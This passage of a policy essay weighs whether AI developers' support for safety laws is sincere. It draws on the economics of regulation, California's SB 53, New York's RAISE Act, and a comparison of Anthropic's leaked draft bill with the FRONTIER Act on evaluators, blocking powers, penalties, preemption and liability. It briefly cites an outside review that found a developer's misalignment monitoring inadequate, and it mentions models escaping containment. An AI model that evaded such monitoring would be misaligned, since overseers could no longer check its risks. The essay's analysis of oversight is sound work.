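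In 1985 British scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole. DuPont's scientists concluded the next year that growing CFC production would significantly deplete the ozone layer, and in September 1986 the company endorsed international limits. It later supported the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which required production to fall by half by 2000. Maxwell and Briscoe find that DuPont preferred the treaty to a stricter American law that would have ended production faster. Its support also depended on assurances that the treaty would give European producers no advantage.

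The company still resisted deeper cuts. On March 4, 1988, its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to US senators that the science did not point to a need for dramatic reductions, according to *Du Pont*, a critical report by Greenpeace. Later that month a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. A company official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week, which may be true, but managers had understood the commercial case since 1986. *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, an article in the MIT Sloan Management Review, later quoted DuPont manager Michael Parr as saying that "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle" in this industry.

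DuPont's plan went less well than the company had hoped. Electronics manufacturers, its most profitable remaining CFC customers, switched to water-based cleaning or stopped needing to clean their circuit boards. Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes. But a company that loses money on a rule it supported may have miscalculated, so its motive should be judged by what it expected to gain or lose when it acted. DuPont's later setbacks therefore don't make its 1986 decision a sacrifice.

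Both the science and the expected profits gave DuPont reason to support limits, so its support doesn't show which of them moved the company. That may not matter to a legislator who only wants the law passed. Maxwell and Briscoe recommend looking for companies that stand to gain from an environmental rule and recruiting them as allies.

### Which companies backed the 2009 climate bill

Philip Morris and DuPont are famous partly because they fit the theory so well. A fairer test would include companies not chosen for that reason, and research published in 2020 did this for the American Clean Energy and Security Act, which would have capped carbon emissions and let companies trade permits. The House passed the bill on June 26, 2009. Companies in the same industry often disagreed about it. For example, the aluminum producer Alcoa campaigned for it, while its competitor Noranda threatened to move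 to Mexico.

The research starts from a model in which two companies sell the same product and a stricter rule raises what each pays to make a unit of it. A company's profit in the model is

(*a* − 2*c* + *k*)² / 9,

where *a* reflects the strength of demand, *c* is the company's own cost per unit, and *k* is its rival's. The company's own cost counts double, so it gains from the rule only if its rival's cost rises by more than twice as much. If the rule adds $1 to its own unit cost and $3 to its rival's, its profit goes up. If the rule adds $1 and $1.50, its profit goes down. Competitors outside the law's reach raise the bar: with one foreign competitor added to the market, the domestic rival's cost has to rise by more than three times as much.

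The data covered 8,216 publicly traded US companies in 276 industries. A company counted as a supporter if it disclosed lobbying and publicly favored the bill. The study estimated the bill's cost to a company's competitors from the share of them in areas that relied heavily on coal power, or the share in areas with coal reserves. When either share was one standard deviation above average, a company was about 70 percent more likely to lobby for the bill, relative to the overall rate. The comparison controlled for the company's own location, size and productivity, among other things.

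This is a correlation across thousands of companies, and any one company with vulnerable rivals may still care about the climate.

A company's stake can also change once a rule is in force. The electricity supplier Xcel Energy opposed a renewable energy requirement that Colorado voters approved in 2004. It then found that the requirement hurt its biggest competitors, which ran older gas plants, much more than it hurt Xcel. In 2007 it joined a successful campaign for a stricter requirement.

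The two-to-one result applies to costs that grow with each unit sold. Many AI safety duties, such as publishing a report or hiring an auditor, cost about the same however many customers a developer has, so they shift business only if they drive a rival out of the market or slow it down. A $10 million audit is unlikely to do either to Google or OpenAI.

### What share prices can show

Investors also have to estimate a company's stake, and they lose money if they get it wrong. Economists infer these estimates from share prices using event studies, which compare how a company's shares moved after some news with how they would normally have moved given the market as a whole. The 2020 research did this for the climate bill, following manufacturers' shares for ten days after the House vote. On average, the shares did worse than expected given the market. In many industries, though, a minority of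 companies did better than expected, which suggests that investors thought they would profit from the bill.

A result like that can undermine a company's claim to be making a sacrifice. But prices move only on news that investors didn't expect. If investors already thought a bill had an 80 percent chance of passing, its passage would move the price by only a fifth of the bill's full effect. Other news in the same days can also hide the effect or cause a similar price change.

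A rise in a company's share price can also mean that investors expect the rule to be weak. *Market responses to global governance* argues that European companies that received free carbon permits could gain from international climate agreements because the agreements helped keep lax domestic rules in place. Share prices also can't show whether managers would still have supported the rule if the company stood to lose from it.

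Event studies are of little use for the AI laws passed so far. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had no publicly traded shares when California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company did, but they are so large that any effect on their share prices would be too small to detect. A rule costing $10 million a year for ten years would take about 0.01 percent off the value of a $1 trillion company, whose share price can easily move 1 percent in a day.

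### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heavier duties apply only to those whose revenue, including affiliated companies' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. These large developers must publish a safety framework, summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Smaller covered developers have to publish only basic facts about a new model, such as its release date and intended uses. Like the large ones, they must also report serious safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

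New York's RAISE Act originally applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that amendments signed in March 2026 replaced this test with California's revenue threshold. The original test could have covered a newcomer with rich investors and few customers, but such a company is now exempt from the heavier duties. The change leaves a safety gap, since a developer's low revenue doesn't make its model less dangerous, but it also counts against the suspicion that the law exists to keep newcomers out.

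Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, notes that startups dispute whether such exemptions spare them in practice. A large customer may, for instance, insist that a startup meet the same standards. Legislators could check this by asking startups what they have spent on meeting those standards.

The revenue threshold gives the six companies in this report no advantage over one another, because all of them exceed it once affiliates are included. Any advantage would have to come from differences in compliance costs, and publishing documents is cheap for companies of their size. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. The enacted law only requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, so companies that support it are committing to less expense than they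 would have under the earlier version.

SB 53 also requires much that the leading developers were already doing. According to the legislature's findings in the AGORA text, the major developers had already made it standard practice to publish safety frameworks, although some reported too little. A developer can meet the law's reporting duty for new models with the system card it would have published anyway.

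Even a developer that already published all this gives up some freedom, because if it makes a material change to its framework, it has to publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. This is a smaller burden for a developer that means to keep its promises than for one that hopes to drop them quietly, which is the kind of difference Spence's condition requires. But the burden is probably still small compared with the benefit of being believed.

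Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53 (California Legislature, 2025), and its supporters could reasonably expect another bill to follow if it failed. The alternative to the RAISE amendments was much clearer, because the original act was already law. Governor Kathy Hochul had signed it in December 2025 while complaining that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). A developer that welcomed the amendments was therefore welcoming relief from that law. The amended act resembles SB 53, so complying with it adds little for a developer that already complies in California, apart from the payments that, according to BillTrack50, large developers must make toward the cost of administering it.

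So a large developer that already published its safety practices probably had almost nothing to gain or lose from either law. Its support is equally weak evidence of sincerity and of an attempt to hurt competitors.

### The charge that safety rules target open-weight rivals

A developer with a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access. It can watch for misuse, correct the model and withdraw it. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can do none of this for the copies other people have downloaded. A rule that required such control might require little change from closed developers while making open release impossible. Closed developers would then be rid of competitors whose models anyone can run, and critics suspect that this is why some closed developers want safety rules.

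Whether the charge is fair depends on the text of the rule. A duty to be able to shut a model down burdens open developers far more than closed ones, unless the law limits it to copies the developer controls. SB 53 has no such duty. Under the definitions in the AGORA text, releasing a model for others to modify or copy requires the same report as selling access to it. The law's cybersecurity provision covers only unreleased weights, so publishing the weights doesn't violate it. The deadline for reporting a safety incident starts when the developer discovers it, which if anything favors a developer that can't see what people do with their copies.

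The charge has more force against Amodei's June 2026 proposal. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reports that he called for mandatory testing of frontier models and wanted the release of unsafe ones "blocked or reversed". Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. A government can reverse a closed model's release by ordering the company to switch it off, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A cautious regulator would therefore probably demand stronger proof of safety before allowing an open release.

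The reply is that this extra caution is reasonable because a mistake that can't be undone justifies more careful checks beforehand. A rule based on risk will therefore burden open models more, even if nobody wrote it to help closed ones. I find this convincing as a defense of the rule, but it doesn't settle why a closed developer supports it, because the developer could believe the argument and still profit from the rule.

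One test of the company's motive is whether it also supports strict, expensive security requirements for its own weights. A closed developer cannot recall stolen weights any more than an open developer can recall published ones, so a company that worries about irreversible release should want to prevent theft too. If it wants tough rules for models that others publish but only loose rules for securing its own, rivalry becomes a more likely explanation for its position.

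## Does the company accept enforcement it does not control?

Even a strict safety or security rule places little burden on a developer if nobody outside the company can check whether the developer complies. A company that judges its own compliance can follow a rule while that is easy, then find a reason to stop when it becomes difficult. If outsiders judge compliance, the company gives up that option without knowing how much it will later want it.

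### Why real enforcement is hard to fake

Suppose a law forbids developers to release a model with a certain dangerous flaw. One developer finds the flaw in its new model, and fixing it would delay the release by 60 days and cost $600 million in profit. If the fine is $1 million a day, the company would pay at most $60 million in fines over those 60 days by releasing the model immediately. A company that cared only about profit would break the law even if it were certain to get caught.

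Now suppose the company has annual revenue of $50 billion and the fine is 3 percent of that, or $1.5 billion. It would obey if it thought it had more than a 40 percent chance of having to pay. That chance depends on who looks for violations and who decides whether to act on them. A company that can pick a lenient evaluator may be able to lower that chance to well below 40 percent. If a regulator can block the release, the company can't treat the fine as a cost of doing business.

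Tough enforcement can therefore satisfy Spence's condition. A company that intends to follow a rule pays for little beyond the inspections, while a company that intends to break the rule whenever that is profitable also loses the profit from breaking it. Accepting enforcement is like offering the washing machine guarantee, which is cheap only for a company that makes good machines.

Here too, praising tough enforcement in a bill that has no chance of passing is weak evidence of sincerity, because the company risks little by doing so. Even a law-abiding company can fear enforcement, since regulators make mistakes and sometimes punish political enemies. A company's resistance to outside enforcement is therefore weaker evidence about its sincerity than its acceptance would be.

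### The leaked draft and the FRONTIER Act

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The 37-page draft was last edited on September 29 and was still blank in parts, according to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026). Safety advocates compared it with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called the draft much weaker.

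A reader of any such bill can find out how much control the company keeps by looking for five things:

- who licenses, picks and pays the evaluators
- who can block a model, and on what proof
- how large the penalties are compared with the company's revenue
- whether a regulator can update the standards
- which other enforcers the bill removes through preemption

The table compares the two texts on these points. The column for the draft follows the reporting in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Rijo, Hashim and Stanciuc, 2026). The other column follows the July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) and a summary by PolicyRisk.

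| | Anthropic's draft (September 2026) | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate | Anyone who registers with the Commerce Department and self-certifies | Only organizations that Commerce licenses |
| Who hires the evaluator | The developer | The developer |
| Who can block a model | A federal court in Washington, at Commerce's request | The Commerce Secretary, by an order that takes effect at once |
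| How long a block lasts | 45 days at first | About 45 days, then up to 90, renewable |
| Penalties | Amounts blank or in brackets | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Updating the standards | Commerce can't set standards for evaluators or for safe models | Commerce sets minimum requirements for safety frameworks and reviews them yearly |
| State rules removed | Those on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, plus the power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Those on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |

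The two bills are more alike than the reaction to the draft suggested. Both call for an outside evaluation about every six months and give evaluators 72 hours to alert Commerce to an imminent catastrophe. Both allow a block only if the danger is imminent and could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The draft covers more models, since it applies to those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of FRONTIER's threshold. FRONTIER requires licensed evaluators only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years.

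### Who checks the company

A developer that hires its own evaluator has a reason to prefer a lenient one. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that under Anthropic's draft, auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. The draft forbids payment that depends on the evaluator's findings, but an evaluator who reports a serious problem may still lose the next year's contract.

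Auditors in other industries have behaved as Bullock predicts. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Auditors hired by the plants tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the real figures were higher. For other plants, the experimenters assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common pool and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited polluted less.

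FRONTIER also lets developers choose their evaluators, which is a weakness. But Commerce must revoke an evaluator's license if the models it verified turn out to lack adequate protection against catastrophe, unless the evaluator had reported the problem and the developer failed to fix it. The evaluator also sends its report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't ask for a gentler version before Commerce sees it. Unlike the Gujarat experiment, neither bill has the regulator assign evaluators. A developer that asked the regulator to assign its evaluator would be giving up more control than one that accepted either bill.

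What the evaluator checks also matters. A compliance audit checks whether the developer did what it promised in its own safety framework, so a developer can pass by promising very little. An adequacy assessment tests whether the framework is good enough. FRONTIER requires compliance audits for large developers and both kinds of evaluation for the very largest.

California's SB 53 has this weakness because it holds large developers to frameworks they write themselves. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, complained that Anthropic had created a separate "frontier compliance framework" that was weaker than its main safety policy and had no binding provisions on models it uses internally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Amodei defended the separate framework as necessary for flexibility. A company may well need some flexibility when the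 science changes quickly, but if it writes a looser document for the state to enforce, it keeps some of the power to decide whether it complied.

### Who can block a model, and on what proof

The September draft includes the blocking power that Amodei called for in June, but makes it hard to use. Commerce has to petition the court and make a detailed case separate from anything an evaluator has found. The court decides every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and it must consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public.

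Calvin, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge would probably consider it anyway, since Commerce has to prove the danger exists. But the omission matters because the right standard of proof depends on how bad the catastrophe could be.

Suppose a 45-day block costs the developer and its users $500 million and would reliably prevent an accident. If the accident would do $1 billion in damage, the block is worthwhile only if the accident is at least 50 percent likely. If it would do $100 billion in damage, a likelihood of 0.5 percent is enough. A court that demanded the same strong evidence in both cases would far too often let a model that could do $100 billion in damage keep running.

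Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered the critics in a public statement. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and disputes it point by point in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse. He compared the proposal with the way courts handle urgent workplace and chemical dangers. But he said the bar for using the power can't be so high that nobody uses it when it is needed, and that Anthropic was open to discussing the bar.

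Mowshowitz had two replies. The first was that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with frontier AI could be permanent. The second was that the workplace law Cimino seemed to have in mind lets a court issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. Mowshowitz wants the same sequence for AI, in which the government can take a model down first and the developer can then quickly challenge the decision in court. He thinks the government can already take models down in practice, as it did with Anthropic's Fable 5, but only in an improvised and damaging way.

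FRONTIER comes closer to that sequence. The Secretary must put the factual basis for a final order in writing, describe any corrective action that would remove the danger, and state the criteria for lifting the order. The order binds the developer on receipt.

This seems the better arrangement if the law also provides quick review by a court. A wrongful block costs the developer weeks of sales, which is a serious but recoverable loss, while the harm from a wrongful release might not be recoverable. The main argument against it is that an administration could use the threat of a block to punish a company it disliked, and the company might give in without going to court. A developer worried about this could ask for an independent regulator, a short deadline for judicial review, or compensation for wrongful blocks. These safeguards would limit abuse without making a justified block harder to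 impose.

Critics also objected that the harm threshold is too high. Cimino replied that Anthropic took it from California law and that it should probably be reconsidered now. Mowshowitz agrees that the threshold was always a compromise, and thinks safety advocates can now win a lower one. The objection is fair, but FRONTIER's definition of catastrophic risk uses the same numbers, so the threshold isn't evidence that Anthropic was asking for special treatment.

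Cimino also said the draft does not replace the government's other national security authorities, but according to Stanciuc, it bars every other agency or official from suspending a model. Both could be true if the bill has an exception for national security, so a legislator should ask to see the wording.

### What the penalties amount to

SB 53 caps its civil penalty at $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can sue to collect it. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in under 11 minutes. Anthropic mentioned possible monetary penalties when it endorsed SB 53, but risking a fine of that size over work it was already doing is a small sacrifice.

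FRONTIER's cap is also $1 million, but each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. A year-long violation could cost $365 million, or about 0.7 percent of the same company's revenue. A month-long violation could cost $30 million, which a profit-driven company might be willing to pay to release a model a month early. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue on developers of general-purpose models, so the maximum grows with the company's revenue.

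A company that endorses "penalties" without naming an amount has not yet accepted any particular loss, so legislators should ask it for a figure, preferably as a share of revenue. The blanks in Anthropic's draft may mean only that the drafters wanted Congress to choose the numbers.

Penalties also depend on who can bring a case. Under FRONTIER, the US attorney general can sue, and so can any state attorney general who has opted in to receive the developers' reports. If the federal government sues first, the states have to wait. This partly protects the company from duplicate lawsuits, but a state can still sue if the federal government doesn't. A self-serving company with good connections in Washington would like this provision much less than a company that planned to comply.

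### Preemption and outdated rules

Federal preemption can free a company from enforcement under state law while still letting it say that it supports regulation. Whether replacing state law with federal law is good for the public depends on how much state law disappears, how strong the federal law is, and whether anyone can strengthen it later.

FRONTIER's sponsors retreated on preemption twice. Their discussion draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, Roll Call reported in June (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By July they had narrowed the preemption to the catastrophic-risk issues that the federal bill addressed. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan said this change had won over the advocacy group Public Knowledge, and Nat Purser, policy director at AVERI, which works on AI auditing, also welcomed it. In *FRONTIER Act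 Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI still objected to the narrower preemption and to the lack of any channel for whistleblowers. By December 4, Trahan's revised version no longer overrode any stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A company that says it supports "the FRONTIER Act" should therefore also say which version.

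Anthropic's draft would have displaced roughly the same state laws as the July version, including the frontier AI provisions of SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that a court order against a dangerous model would probably be harder to get than under existing law.

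The draft gave Commerce no power to update the standards either, so only Congress could have strengthened them. Purser thought a bill displacing so many state safety laws should at least create "a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time". This objection is especially strong against a bill from Anthropic, which expects AI to advance extremely quickly. Its co-founder Jack Clark recently said that AI systems might be fully able to improve themselves within the next year. If Anthropic believes that, it should expect rules written in 2026 to become outdated long before Congress replaces them.

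Updates can also weaken a law. FRONTIER lets Commerce raise, but not lower, the computing, revenue and spending thresholds, and raising them would exempt more developers. A reader should therefore check whether a regulator can tighten each standard, loosen it, or both.

Cimino replied that since 2024 Anthropic had wanted Congress to override state AI safety law only in exchange for "a very strong federal standard". He said the draft preserved state laws on children and whistleblowers and the common law on liability. But he conceded that its preemption language was "not precise enough", and said Anthropic would revise it to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down. This change would answer part of Purser's objection, since a state could then raise the standards for evaluators even if Commerce couldn't.

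Broockman's advice to track a position over time is useful here. In June 2025 Amodei publicly opposed a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation and asked Congress for transparency rules instead, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. In June 2026 Anthropic said that state rules should stay unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as the company's own proposal, according to Quartz. The September draft proposed replacing state rules with federal ones that Mowshowitz thought were not clearly better than passing nothing. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for a stronger federal law, with outside testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. By then he held that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed.

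Anthropic's public statements are fairly consistent, but the draft departs from them. The draft is harder to dismiss because Anthropic wrote it for legislators rather than the public. The November position is an improvement, but it came after weeks of criticism, when preemption was losing support in Congress. Anthropic may have been persuaded, or it may have stopped asking for something it could no longer get.

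### What the draft reveals about Anthropic

A company trying only to weaken regulation would probably not have written all of this draft. Hashim, one of the draft's harshest critics, thought it handled company security, models that escape containment, and automated AI research better than FRONTIER did. Anthropic does a lot of automated AI research, so rules on it could become expensive for the company. The draft's lower computing threshold would cover more models, but it probably makes little difference to a developer whose best models are far above both thresholds.

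Cimino also said that the draft set out ideas Anthropic had been advocating for months and left out some newer ones the company was still working on. That is a reasonable explanation for missing provisions, but not for terms that were weaker than those of a bill already before Congress.

Mowshowitz's explanation is that "Anthropic is more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than that the government will fail to enforce them against everyone. The company had reason to be afraid, since by June 2026 it was fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Even a sincere company in that position might want a judge to check the Commerce Secretary's power over it.

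Fear of a hostile administration explains the court petition well. It could also explain the lack of licensing, since an administration might license only evaluators it liked. But it is a poor explanation for stopping states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, because that term protects Anthropic from the states rather than from the federal government. Commercial self-interest explains it more easily.

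Anthropic also resisted early enforcement before it had these enemies. In a 2024 letter quoted in *Re Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, it asked California legislators to change the bill by "focusing on deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement". Anthropic wanted the bill to hold companies responsible for catastrophes they had caused, instead of having the state decide beforehand what precautions they should take. It argued that the catastrophes were still hypothetical and that the industry was still working out best practices.

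Legislators granted part of the request that August. They dropped a planned state division for frontier models and removed the attorney general's power to seek penalties for poor safety practices that had not yet caused harm or an imminent threat. Amodei then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Limiting the attorney general's power was a meaningful concession by the state, because penalties that come only after a catastrophe do not address a developer that takes reckless risks and happens to avoid one.

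The argument that the science was immature was respectable in 2024, and Anthropic stopped relying on it as the field developed. Its reasons in 2026 were different, but they again led it to prefer enforcement that begins late and requires strong proof. However, it endorsed a tougher version of the Massachusetts bill than OpenAI did, and Amodei says that Anthropic also argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed. Legislators who took part in those negotiations could confirm this and say whether Anthropic tried to save the audit requirement that was dropped from SB 53.

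The evidence suggests that Anthropic accepts a good deal of outside inspection but is much more reluctant to let a government stop the company on the government's own judgment. A company gives up less by accepting inspection, so Anthropic's support for it is weaker evidence of sincerity than support for an effective blocking power would be.

### Letting outsiders in voluntarily

A developer can also submit to outside scrutiny before any law requires it. In the autumn of 2026, Amodei proposed that AI companies host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Amodei wrote in November that the company had begun working with such evaluators.

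Embedded evaluators can see things that a company would never put in a report, such as safety staff losing an argument about a release date. But a voluntary arrangement leaves the company with more control than a law would. Unless a contract says otherwise, Anthropic can choose the evaluators, limit what they publish and end the arrangement. How costly the commitment is depends on those terms, so an observer should ask to see them:

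- Can anyone other than the company choose or replace the evaluators?
- Can they publish a critical conclusion without the company's approval, and tell a regulator about a danger at once?
- Does the company have to say publicly if it dismisses them or refuses them access?

There is some evidence about how Anthropic handles outside criticism. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. METR agreed that the risk was low, but mostly not for Anthropic's reasons. It attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that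 the same methods would detect a higher risk.

METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic gave damaging material to a critic, which published an unflattering judgment in October, when the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company that cared only about its image would have had good reason to avoid that.

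But the public got METR's judgment without the examples behind it, and METR had no power to make Anthropic change anything. METR also concluded overall that the risk was low, a finding the company could welcome. The review is good evidence that Anthropic tolerates criticism, but weaker evidence that it would obey a critic who told it to stop.

OpenAI has also let outside evaluators test its models. METR tested GPT-5 before its release in August 2025, but disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published report. This requirement may have protected trade secrets, but it makes the absence of harsh criticism less reassuring, because readers can't tell what OpenAI would have refused to approve.

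Voluntary audits will soon reveal less about any of these companies. The White House has endorsed industry-wide steps similar to Amodei's, and Hashim and colleagues report that it gave frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors. Even a self-serving company would meet that deadline to stay on good terms with the government. An arrangement that a company made before the deadline, or one that gives its auditors more freedom than the government demands, would be better evidence of sincerity.

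### Where the other developers stand

Anthropic has faced the closest scrutiny on enforcement partly because its draft leaked. Other developers may have offered legislators weaker drafts that never became public. The record is too thin to say where OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta or xAI stands on FRONTIER's enforcement terms, and it would be unfair to treat their silence as support or opposition.

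More is known about preemption, though much of it dates from 2025. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to exempt AI developers from state rules in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Google supported preempting state laws on frontier models in a submission that month. In June 2025, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for companies including Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the ten-year freeze on state regulation that Amodei opposed. There is no comparable evidence for xAI.

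On those facts, Anthropic took a less convenient position on preemption in 2025 than OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or Meta. OpenAI's request was the furthest from accepting enforcement it didn't control, since it would have replaced binding state rules with cooperation that a company could withdraw. OpenAI's choice of the milder Massachusetts bill in July 2026 also suggests a reluctance to accept such enforcement. But companies change their positions, and the political climate of late 2026 is very different.

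A legislator could update the comparison by asking all six companies, in writing, whether they support the revised FRONTIER Act, which of its enforcement terms they would change, and whether they would still support it if Commerce assigned the evaluators and fines rose with revenue. A company that answered yes to the last question would be giving up much more control than one that only repeated its support for "strong federal standards".

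## Does the company accept liability for harm?

Liability requires a company to compensate the people it has harmed, so the amount it owes grows with the damage, whereas a regulator's fine goes to the government and usually has a fixed maximum. Victims can also sue even if no regulator wants to act. A company that accepts liability therefore stands to lose its own money if its products do serious harm.

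AI developers already face some liability under tort law, which requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. According to Lawfare, this duty applies to frontier developers by default. Legislators are therefore deciding whether to add to the existing liability or reduce it.

### What each rule would cost

Under negligence, victims have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their harm. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. The law applies strict liability to activities like blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger because they are uncommon and can create large risks even when people are careful. Weil, a law professor, gives these examples in *Your AI Breaks It?* and thinks frontier AI development is similar.

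A liability cap limits how much a company can be made to pay. A safe harbor protects a company from lawsuits if it meets certain requirements. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would have given AI developers protection in exchange for disclosures about how they train and specify their models, as VentureBeat (2025) reported.

Suppose an accident with a frontier model would do $10 billion in damage. A careful developer's model has a 0.5 percent chance of causing it, and a careless developer's model has a 5 percent chance. If the accident happened, victims would have a 20 percent chance of proving negligence against the careful developer and an 80 percent chance against the careless one.

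| Rule | What the careful developer expects to pay | What the careless developer expects to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $10 million | $400 million |
| Strict liability | $50 million | $500 million |
| Strict liability, capped at $1 billion | $5 million | $50 million |
| Safe harbor that both qualify for | Nothing | Nothing |

Suppose that either developer could accept or refuse liability, and that being believed is worth $100 million, as in the earlier examples. Only the careful developer would accept negligence or strict liability, but both would accept the capped version and welcome the safe harbor. An observer therefore needs to know about any caps and exceptions before giving a company credit for supporting "liability".

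Accepting liability is informative because the cost a company expects depends on how much harm it expects to cause. Outsiders can't tell whether a developer's risk is 0.5 percent or 5 percent, but the developer has probably tested the model more than anyone else. The Institute for Law & AI also points out that society can make developers liable without first settling how dangerous AI is. A developer that thinks the danger is tiny should expect to pay little.

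If a company tells legislators that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely and that liability for one would be an unbearable burden, the legislators should ask it to reconcile the two claims. It may be able to, because lawsuits are expensive even for a company that wins them, and juries can blame the wrong party.

What negligence liability would cost a company also depends on what courts consider reasonable care. According to Lawfare, regulations and industry standards can strongly influence their decisions, so a company that helps write its industry's safety standards may also help define the care it owes. The Institute for Law & AI doubts that the usual analysis of reasonable care is adequate for the most serious AI risks. If nobody knows how to make a model reliably safe, a developer could follow the best available practice and still impose a large risk on everyone else.

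Ramakrishnan proposes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that courts strengthen negligence law instead of replacing it. One change would let people recover for economic or emotional injury when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. Another would borrow the malfunction doctrine from product liability, which lets a victim rely on the way a product failed without identifying the exact defect. A company that says it accepts liability for negligence could still oppose these changes, which would greatly affect how much it pays.

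### Why a self-serving company might accept it

A company's willingness to accept liability shows how dangerous it thinks its products are, not why it supports regulation. A self-serving developer with a safe model would accept liability because it expects to pay little. So would an overconfident developer whose managers estimate the risk at 0.5 percent when it is really 5 percent.

Rich companies can also bear liability more easily. A $1 billion judgment would cost a $1 trillion company 0.1 percent of its value but would bankrupt most startups. A startup's refusal to accept liability is therefore weak evidence that its product is dangerous, and a large company might welcome a liability rule that scared away the startup's investors.

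Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' markets. Open-source AI could suffer because a developer that publishes its weights can't control the copies but might have to pay for harm they cause. A developer that is liable for what its customers build might prefer to build and control the product itself. A large closed developer could profit from both effects, so its support for strict liability would not necessarily be a sacrifice.

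A catastrophe could also do more damage than any company could pay for. A developer with $1 billion in assets can't pay more than $1 billion, so unlimited strict liability costs it no more than the capped version in the table. A developer worth $1 trillion could pay at most a fifth of the damage from a $5 trillion catastrophe. Accepting liability is therefore least informative about the worst outcomes, which frontier safety laws are mainly meant to prevent. Compulsory insurance would help with smaller accidents, because insurers would have reason to charge careless developers more, but no insurer could cover the largest ones.

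Some people also oppose heavy liability for public-spirited reasons. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025) argues that innovative technologies have very often had limited exposure to lawsuits, and lists COVID vaccines, SpaceX launches, cell phone towers and social media. The pattern is real, but it doesn't show that the protection caused the innovation. In some of those industries, the government also provided close supervision in place of lawsuits. For instance, launching a commercial rocket from American soil requires a federal license. A developer that wants the rocket industry's protection from lawsuits should be willing to accept something like its licensing.

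### OpenAI and the Illinois shield

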